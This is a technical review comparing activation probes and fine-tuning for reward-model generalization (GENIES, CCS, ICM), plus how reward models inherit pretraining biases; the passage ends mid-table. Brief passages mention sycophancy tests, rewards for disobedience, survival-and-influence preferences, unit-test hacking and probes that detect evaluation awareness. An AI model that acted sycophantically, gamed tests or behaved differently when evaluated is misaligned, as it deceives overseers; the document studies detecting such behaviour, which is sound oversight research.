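Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built it on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In GENIES, each response appears twice, followed both times by a question asking whether the responder successfully follows the instruction. One copy ends in "Yes" and the other in "No." CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" copies and the average "No" activation from all the "No" copies, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.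 It then trains a linear probe with a sigmoid output to give each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No," by minimizing

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the examples. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the evasive solution of giving everything 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

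Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can find a direction without determining which end means "true." In their own evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so accuracy could not fall below 50 percent. Features other than truth can also satisfy the loss, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that another salient feature may dominate.

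Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) is a hybrid that Clymer and colleagues devised. It uses the same "Yes" and "No" copies but also uses the labels. Write φ for a head's output, P for a preferred response and D for a dispreferred one. For each source pair, CRA computes

[φ(P, Yes) − φ(P, No)] − [φ(D, Yes) − φ(D, No)]

and averages the result. "Yes" is true of the preferred response and false of the other, so the first bracket contains the difference between true and false plus the difference between the two words. In the second bracket, the difference between true and false has the opposite sign. Subtracting the brackets cancels the effect of the words and doubles the effect of truth, at least if the two effects simply add. CRA then keeps the 48 best heads, as Mass Mean Shift does.

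### Results

The results below are for LLaMA-30B. The first column of numbers is average differential elicitation on the 15 hardest shifts. A method that matched target-tuned capability on every shift would score 0.48. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the same kind of data a method was tuned on. Judging by the column's heading in the paper, this data probably came from the 15 target datasets.

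| Method | 15 hardest shifts | All extreme shifts | All probing shifts | In-distribution accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| LAT, first prompt | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| CRA | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| LAT, second prompt | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| CCS | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.53 | – |
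| LoRA | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Five-shot prompting | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Prompt-tuning | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

Mass Mean Shift scored three times as high as LoRA on the hardest shifts, even though LoRA was 8 percentage points more accurate on familiar data. Prompt-tuning and the random baseline scored lowest, which counts against the idea that changing less of the network is enough to make it generalize. LAT did worse with the second prompt, which explicitly asks the model about instruction-following, than with the first.

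The activation-reading methods that did best on in-distribution data also generally did best on the hard shifts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that these methods find similar representations and differ mainly in how well they extract them. Across all the methods, however, in-distribution accuracy predicts performance on the hard shifts poorly. LAT with its first prompt and prompt-tuning both reach 0.84 in distribution, but one averages 0.09 on the hard shifts and the other −0.01.

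The calibration results are weaker evidence for probing than they seem. Clymer and colleagues sort predictions into five bins by stated probability, compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and take the root mean square of the five differences. They converted each probe's cosine similarity to a probability with a logistic curve fitted to source data. LoRA's probabilities came from the difference between its scores, without a separate calibration step, so adding one may remove some of its larger error. A low calibration error also doesn't show that a classifier is useful, since the random baseline has by far the lowest error.

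### Credit for chance-level accuracy

Differential elicitation measures the gain over the perplexity baseline, so random guessing scores above zero wherever that baseline is worse than chance. This happens often among the probing shifts, and random guessing averages 0.08 across all of them, almost the same as LoRA's 0.09.

CCS is the clearest example of the problem. Its in-distribution accuracy is 0.53, barely better than guessing, yet it ties with LoRA on the 15 hardest shifts and has the highest average on the probing shifts. It beats the random baseline on each of the 15 hardest shifts, by 0.01 to 0.14. An uninformative probe would produce this pattern if the evaluation always picked the more favorable of the two ways to read its output. Clymer and colleagues used the original CCS code but do not say how they chose between the two.

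Subtracting the random baseline's score from a method's score cancels the perplexity baseline and leaves the method's accuracy minus 0.5, divided by target-tuned capability. Guessing scores zero on this measure. Mass Mean Shift and LoRA both average 0.31 on the extreme shifts, or roughly 80 percent accuracy. On the probing shifts, Mass Mean Shift averages 0.06 and LoRA 0.01, so neither is far above chance.

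The paper labels its control only "Random," and the control's near-perfect calibration is what coin flips with a stated probability of 50 percent would give. A random direction in the activations would be a stricter control, because a single random direction could score well above or below 50 percent if the pairs all differ in one dominant feature. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use. Random directions stayed near chance at every layer of six models over 10 repetitions, so the probes' success came from the trained direction rather than some general property of the activations.

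### How much of the lead comes from one shift

On the length shift, LoRA scored 0.00, the random baseline 0.52 and Mass Mean Shift 0.63. LoRA therefore preferred the shorter, worse response almost every time, while Mass Mean Shift was right on about 61 percent of pairs. Most of Mass Mean Shift's score comes from not having learned the length rule thoroughly. Only the margin of about 0.11 over the random baseline comes from recognizing the better response.

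Averaging the shift-by-shift results, with and without this shift, gives the following figures.

| Method | Average in the summary results | Recomputed, all 15 shifts | Recomputed, without the length shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| LAT, first prompt | 0.09 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| CRA | 0.09 | 0.097 | 0.072 |
| LoRA | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| CCS | 0.04 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
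| Random | −0.01 | 0.017 | −0.019 |

The recomputed averages differ from the ones Clymer and colleagues report. LoRA's differs by 0.04, which is far too much to be rounding error, so they may come from different runs. Mass Mean Shift leads LoRA by 0.065 in the recomputed averages, rather than the reported 0.08. Excluding the length shift reduces that lead to 0.025 and moves LoRA up to second place.

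Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from one kind of sycophancy, on which Mass Mean Shift scored 0.23 and LoRA −0.10. On the other 13 shifts, the two methods average 0.102 and 0.100. Dropping Mass Mean Shift's two best results after seeing them is unfair to it, and a developer would want to avoid failures like LoRA's on those two shifts. But LoRA did better on 8 of the 15 shifts, and if we treat the 15 as a sample of possible shifts, the standard error of the 0.065 lead is about 0.05. Clymer and colleagues also picked shifts on which LoRA generalized poorly, which favors any alternative to LoRA.

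Probing did better than LoRA fine-tuning on the sycophancy pairs. Mass Mean Shift was right on about 74 percent of them and LAT with its first prompt on about 91 percent, compared with about 42 percent for LoRA. All three learned from the same mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions. The network evidently contained information that could distinguish the responses in these pairs, but the LoRA-tuned model did not use it.

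Other apparent advantages are less useful. In the shift from low-quality to high-quality responses, Mass Mean Shift scored 0.22 and LoRA scored 0.09, both below the random baseline of 0.38. Both methods usually ranked the worse response higher, though Mass Mean Shift did so less often.

Even Mass Mean Shift is close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Judging by the random baseline, these are the quality shift, the Reddit debates, TruthfulQA, a test of preferences about survival and influence, the rewards for disobedience and the questions that request a wrong answer. The Reddit result is weak evidence, because even a human checker often disagreed with those labels. Mass Mean Shift was right only about one time in ten on the requests for a wrong answer. Its direction there evidently tracked factual correctness rather than instruction-following,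 the same mistake the LoRA-tuned model made.

### Later comparisons of probes and fine-tuning

The most informative later comparison, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), tests reward models that judge responses to images. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 15,000 preference pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset. In one run they fine-tuned the whole language model, and in another they froze the network and trained only a linear head of 2,048 numbers on one of its intermediate layers. They also trained a head on the frozen network using 15,000 pairs that needed no annotator, made by changing a color, number, size or spatial word in a web caption.

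| Training pairs | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, items absent from RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.727 |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen linear head | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
| Altered captions | Frozen linear head | 0.820 | 0.673 | 0.747 |

With the same training pairs, fine-tuning was clearly better than the frozen head on familiar data and on both outside benchmarks. This is the opposite of what the GENIES leaderboard would lead us to expect. On Multimodal RewardBench, the frozen head barely beat the untrained model's probabilities, which scored 0.563. The RLAIF-V pairs are subtler than those in GENIES, and a single direction may not capture enough of the difference between the responses.

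Changing the training pairs helped the head on the frozen network about as much as fine-tuning did. The caption result needs qualification, because captions are longer and the head saw more than twice as many tokens. Multimodal RewardBench also has a safety category in which response length largely determines the score. Heads trained on altered captions scored 0.998 on it with the 2-billion-parameter network and 0.187 with the 8-billion one, because the learned length preference reversed between the two. A head on a frozen network can therefore also learn a length rule, even though most of the altered captions were exactly as long as the originals. On the five categories that Li, Fan and colleagues consider informative, fine-tuning on RLAIF-V led by 0.613 to 0.574.

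Probes have done better at choosing among a model's own solutions. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored mathematics solutions with a linear function of the hidden states that the policy produced while writing them. Best-of-N accuracy on MATH averaged 57.5 percent with this linear function, compared with 51.1 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model they fine-tuned on the same data. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because the linear function used the policy's activations and the fine-tuned model received only the text. The training and test problems also came from the same datasets.

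*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, but the transfer is from hard problems to easy ones. The probe was trained on competition problems from MATH500 and then guided a search over solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Accuracy was 94.4 percent with the probe, 92.8 percent with an implicit process reward model (one that scores individual steps), and 90.7 percent without any search.

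Probes can also lose accuracy on test prompts that other people wrote using a different method. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the dataset they were trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On an independently written dataset, they scored between 0.669 and 0.840. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt fell from 0.728 to 0.640, so the probes still scored higher, but by only 0.03 in one model family.

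More elaborate probes do not necessarily generalize better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression with probes built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. Logistic regression generalized better overall when they changed the language or wording of the test prompts on eight tasks, although they had expected the interpretable features to make probes more robust.

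How a fine-tuned model computes its score also affects how well it generalizes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that apply a linear head to the hidden states with implicit reward models, which compute the reward from token probabilities. Even with the same base model, data and loss, the implicit models often generalized worse when the wording of responses changed.

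Developers can also compromise between freezing a network and fine-tuning it without restriction. Le and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and added a penalty on the squared distance between the tuned model's final-layer activations and those of a frozen copy. On preference datasets the model had not trained on, this reduced the average shortfall from the ceiling model from 6.4 to 5.5 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy on familiar data. For a Llama model trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty raised the model's lead over its weak teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points, while stopping training early raised it only to 3.8.

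The weakest of the three penalties they tried worked best in that setting. An infinitely strong penalty would produce roughly a frozen probe, so the result suggests that the network needed to change, though not by much. When Le and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the same source dataset, the penalty lowered its accuracy on the same target from about level with its weak teacher's to 2.6 points below it. Keeping a network close to its pretrained state helps only if its existing features favor the right responses on the target task.

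## What reward models carry over from pretraining

When preference data fit several rules equally well, as in the GENIES probing shifts, something other than the labels must determine which rule a reward model learns. Two studies suggest that pretraining helps determine it. GENIES compares reward models' preferences with the probabilities that the untuned network assigns to the same responses, and a 2026 study compares reward models built on different base models.

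### Shared mistakes with the perplexity baseline

The perplexity baseline picks the response to which the untuned model assigns a higher probability, without using any preference labels. Yet its accuracy on a target dataset predicts LLaMA-30B's accuracy on the same dataset after LoRA tuning on the source. Across the GENIES shifts, the correlation is r = 0.7, which accounts for about half of the variation in the tuned model's accuracy.

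The tuned model and the baseline also make many of the same mistakes. They agreed on 70 percent of target examples, while the tuned model was right on only 66 percent on average. Clymer and colleagues point out that it would have scored better if its task had been to predict the baseline's choices. If their mistakes were independent, a baseline that was 50 to 75 percent accurate would have agreed with the tuned model on only 50 to 58 percent of examples. Some of the extra agreement arises because both do well on the same datasets, but within most datasets, the tuned model was also less accurate on the examples the baseline got wrong.

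On the length shift, the tuned model almost always preferred the shorter, worse response. The baseline was also wrong on nearly every pair, judging by the score for random guessing, so a preference for probable text would explain the tuned model's failure just as well as a preference for short text does. On other shifts, the tuned model and the baseline had different results. A model tuned on mathematics got 65 percent of pairs right on a test of personality traits, while the baseline got 87 percent.

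Clymer and colleagues suspected that larger models might depend less on perplexity. To check, they calculated what share of the examples that either the tuned model or the baseline got wrong were ones that both got wrong. This share grew with model size, even though the tuned model and the baseline were both becoming more accurate on the extreme shifts, which by itself would tend to shrink the overlap.

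Reward models are not built to favor probable text, as models that generate text are. Clymer and colleagues replaced the layer that produces token probabilities with a randomly initialized one, so before tuning, a high score had no connection to a high probability. Tuning is also symmetric, so swapping the "good" and "bad" labels would produce a model with the opposite preferences. Any link between score and perplexity must come from the training pairs or from the features the pretrained network provides to the new layer.

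### Three explanations

Differences in how well the network understands the tasks probably don't explain why the baseline and the tuned model do well on the same ones. Target-tuned capability was close to 1 for most shifts, so the network could have judged most of the targets correctly with the right tuning. Capability also hardly correlated with accuracy after source tuning (r < 0.07). This evidence is weaker for tasks like the density puzzles, where tuning on the target may have taught the network a new skill.

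Low perplexity could instead be a spurious cue in the source data. Wrong answers tend to be harder to predict because there are more ways to get an answer wrong than right. Choosing the more probable response gives the right answer on 78 percent of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67 percent for the probing shifts. A reward model could learn this rule and apply it to the target.

Clymer and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. If it is right, reward models should share more of the baseline's mistakes when the rule works better on their source data. The correlation between the two was only 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. They also reversed and swapped source and target datasets to obtain training data on which the rule is usually wrong. A reward model relying on perplexity should learn from such data to prefer improbable text. The correlation between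 its accuracy and the baseline's should then turn negative, but it disappeared instead.

That result weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because many of the repurposed datasets were narrow. In the sycophancy data, for example, the preferred responses often contain the same words, so a model could learn to rely on those words instead of perplexity.

The third explanation is that features common in pretraining data, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, are more salient to the network, so it learns them first during fine-tuning. Text with these features also tends to be probable, so a reward model that learned them would often agree with the baseline without tracking probability itself. Clymer and colleagues say their results support this only weakly. The repurposed datasets are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since a salient feature can count against a response as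 easily as for it, which should also have produced a negative correlation. Clymer and colleagues did not measure how salient any feature was or vary how often it appeared in pretraining, so the explanation remains untested.

They also note that differential elicitation correlates strongly across tuning methods, and infer that the methods use similar representations that go beyond perplexity. But the metric subtracts the same baseline accuracy from every method's score, which would produce some correlation anyway.

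### Probable text in preference data

Later evidence makes the spurious-cue explanation more plausible for real preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset in which human raters had given both responses the same score for correctness. They then modeled the helpfulness rating as

r = r_true + α log π_ref

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and π_ref is the probability that a base model gives it. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Raters therefore favored more probable text even when correctness was equal, and a reward model that fits their ratings well will learn to do the same.

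This preference can compound during reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal policy includes a factor of the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. If this power is 2 and the base model makes one of two equally useful responses three times as likely as the other, the optimal policy makes it nine times as likely.

AI judges show a similar pattern. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) reports that three models used as critics were more likely to call a math solution wrong when they assigned its text a lower probability.

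In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores of five current scalar reward models correlate with how distinctively a response resembles a particular language model's writing. To measure this resemblance, they took the probabilities that ten language models gave to 4,800 responses and subtracted from each model's probability the median for the other nine. The average correlation with reward, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The subtraction also removes whatever makes a text probable to all ten models, so the low averages don't show that these reward models have stopped favoring probable text in general.

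### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response to one prompt. That is about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. For a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", this exhaustive search is certain to find the highest-scoring single-token answer.

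Ten leading reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. The effect was significant in all ten when the prompt asked for the best thing ever and in seven when it asked for the worst. But positive words are more common in English, and after an adjustment for sentiment the effect was significant in two models for the "best thing" prompt and eight for the "worst thing" prompt. The "worst thing" result is therefore better evidence that word frequency itself raises the reward. The researchers suggest this effect may be leakage from the base model.

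Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to very different answers. The one built on Gemma favored variations of "love," and the one built on Llama favored variations of "freedom."

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this difference was systematic, using two word lists that psychologists had developed and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom," "success," "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love," "family," "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half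 for the worst. For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, which would not be expected if the models simply favored a word like "love" whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

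Llama-based models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while those of the Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words.

The moral-foundations results are harder to interpret. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the models may score those words differently regardless of the question.

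Ten published reward models are also a small and uneven sample. Several share a developer or training data, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. In the 2025 study, the base model alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens, but most of that 27 percent could also be explained by differences in their position on the RewardBench leaderboard.

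### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same difference in the language models underlying these reward models. They ranked 82 Big Two nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies, by how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each one as an answer. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions both showed this pattern, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

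They then expressed the gap between the two language models as a reward. When reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β turns a model π₁ into a model π₂, the ideal result is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β [log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt and doesn't affect their order. This is the implicit reward from DPO, but the formula works for any two models that give every response some probability. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it describes the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

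The raw difference in log-probabilities is misleading for very rare tokens. Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹. The log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever answer with it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The code fragment now scores about 0.000000003. A word to which Gemma gives 5 percent and Llama 50 percent scores 0.63.

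To validate the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy." When they used the measure to compare the copy with the original, all ten words ranked at the top.

In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of some 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap generally widened with model size. Larger models don't necessarily have more sharply opposed values, because the score depends on probability and so also rises when each model becomes more certain of the answer it already favored.

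### How much preference data it takes

Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, both instruction-tuned, and used the same data, loss and LoRA settings for each. One dataset, Skywork, has about 77,000 preference pairs. They also drew samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

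With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints (1,000 steps apart), and then leveled off without closing. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors," while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy."

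The amount of preference data affected the final gap, but its source made little difference. Largely removing the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models required roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favored communion more strongly than Gemma's. Their gap with the Llama-based models persisted at 106,000 pairs and seemed to widen during training on Skywork.

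Two published reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a training method that deliberately preserves the network's ability to generate text. This may also preserve its biases, so the amount of data alone can't explain the result. The figure of 100,000 is rough because it comes from models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, one prompt and two dimensions of value.

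Even the smallest of these training sets was 20 times the size of those in GENIES. If inherited preferences fade only gradually, the base model should still have had a large influence on the GENIES reward models. General preference data may also correct a particular bias inefficiently, since few of the pairs are likely to depend on a choice between freedom and love. By contrast, six examples from the target were often enough to change the result in GENIES.

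### How far the findings support one account

The two studies are consistent with the idea that preference data determines the scores where it is informative, and the pretrained network's existing tendencies determine them elsewhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide the cleanest evidence that pretraining has this kind of effect. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data.

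The 25 reward models at each size had nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. When one of them picked the best of several responses, however, models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. On summarization and dialogue tasks, two reward models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The runs differed only in their seed, so the base model must have caused the additional disagreement between models from different runs.

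Other results support this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the comparison groups reward models by training data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how policies balance honesty and kindness in situations such as describing a friend's bad cake. Policies that started from Qwen and Llama kept different balances throughout training with two preference datasets and two algorithms, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

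But GENIES and the 2026 study measure different things. GENIES compares one model's rewards with its own probabilities on tasks that have a right answer, while Christian and colleagues compare model families on value questions that have no right answer. They found that the family that assigns higher probability to communion words also produces reward models that score those words higher. Because this result compares category medians, it doesn't establish that a word's probability predicts its reward within a single model. The 2025 study gives a reason to doubt that it does, since the most probable answers from fine-tuned language models included many words like "The" and "A," which were not among the words the reward models scored highest.

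The 2026 study makes the salience explanation of the GENIES result more credible, because it shows that a tendency can pass from a base model to its reward models and survive training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. But it doesn't settle which explanation is right. A direct test would vary how often a feature appears in pretraining and then measure whether reward models favor it.

Developers can reduce the problem by combining reward models from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that these ensembles generalized better than ensembles from a single pretraining run, and both did better than individual reward models. Policies could still exploit errors that every member shared. All five pretraining runs used the same text corpus, so a bias in that corpus could affect the whole ensemble.

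## Easy-to-hard and label-free methods under misleading features

If some features are more salient than others to a pretrained network, methods that get little or no guidance from labels on the target task are most at risk. These include easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation, which uses unlabeled examples of the hard task and relies on what the pretrained model has already learned about correct or helpful answers. Both have done well on standard benchmarks, in some cases about as well as training on correct labels.

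In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches on less favorable data. They argue that earlier test sets were too favorable in three ways: truth was usually the most salient feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer.

### Finding labels by internal coherence

The most impressive label-free results come from internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM looks for labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. It gives a set of labels D the score

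U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the model gives that label, and I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The constant α starts at 50. The rules about contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. Without the second rule, ICM almost always gave every preference pair the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

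Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rules require one claim in each pair to be labeled true. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because each label makes the other more probable, given the model's understanding of "harmless."

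Thousands of examples have too many possible labelings to check, so ICM searches step by step. It begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labeled examples, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score, and it keeps a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls. For Δ = 5, that probability is 61 percent at the start and about 2 percent after 1,000 steps. ICM can also relabel earlier examples, and its accuracy fell only moderately when all its starting labels were wrong.

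The table shows test accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 models. The last column is for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free probe from the GENIES comparison.

| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grade-school math solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 67.0 |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 63.0 |
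| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per pair) | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | – |

Five human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time on the blog posts. Label-free methods are meant for this situation, since labels from these annotators would have been worse than the model's own judgment.

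ICM's labels also worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes probably follow a pattern too, which a reward model could learn and apply consistently.

### Label-free reward models and poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on them, starting from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then trained one assistant against this reward model and another against a reward model trained on production-quality human labels. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants,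 so the comparison would miss any bias that all three reward models shared.

On RewardBench, the Sonnet reward model trained with ICM was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult categories, the human-labeled model reached 66 percent accuracy while most of the others were close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. The advantage therefore moved toward human labels from Haiku to Sonnet, although Wen and colleagues expect label-free training to do better once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks.

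They also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The prompt included only the instruction to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because neither the poems nor the instructions indicated which poem was preferred. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same limit. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and choosing them works when that model closely approximates whatever generated the data.

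The poem test uses a preference that the model had no reason to consider. A developer could also describe the right concept clearly and still get labels for a different, more salient one. ICM's original benchmarks were poorly suited to detecting this second problem.

### Simpler methods that come close

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether ICM's results depended on its elaborate search. One alternative they tried was bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first labels some examples without demonstrations. It then labels more examples using eight of those labeled examples as demonstrations, and the newly labeled examples become the demonstrations in the final prompt.

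On Alpaca, a single demonstration with a random label was enough to bring the model within 1 percentage point of prompting with correct labels. On GSM8K, prompts with random labels reached about 61 percent and prompts with correct labels about 68 percent. Bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to help much there. On both datasets, fine-tuning on the model's own zero-shot predictions, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Matching correct labels on these benchmarks is therefore an easy test.

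Accuracy with correct labels is low partly because the training sets were small. It rose by about 10 points with more than ten times as many examples. Most of the simple label-free methods did not improve with the extra data, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that scale.

They also found problems with two of ICM's best results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used information about which answers share the same correct label. For instance, it grouped together several false answers to a question about the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government. If the model recognized one as false, the rule labeled the others false too. On the blog posts, their plain zero-shot prompt scored about 75 percent, compared with about 65 percent in the original study, and prompting with correct labels scored about 78 percent.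 The model still beat the human annotators easily, but ICM had only a few points to add to the zero-shot score.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to 46 percent before it had labeled 256 examples. A developer with no correct labels would not know when to stop. ICM also took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping rather than ICM in their tests.

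### How the stress tests work

Each method in the study by Canavan and colleagues starts from a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and can use unlabeled examples of the hard task, labeled examples of a much easier task, or both. The method gets no information about which misleading features are present, how many examples are true, or which questions have an answer. The model judges each claim without first writing out any reasoning.

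| Method | Training data | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Compares the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative answer |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Unlabeled hard examples | Makes the same comparison, with the model's own earlier labels in the prompt |
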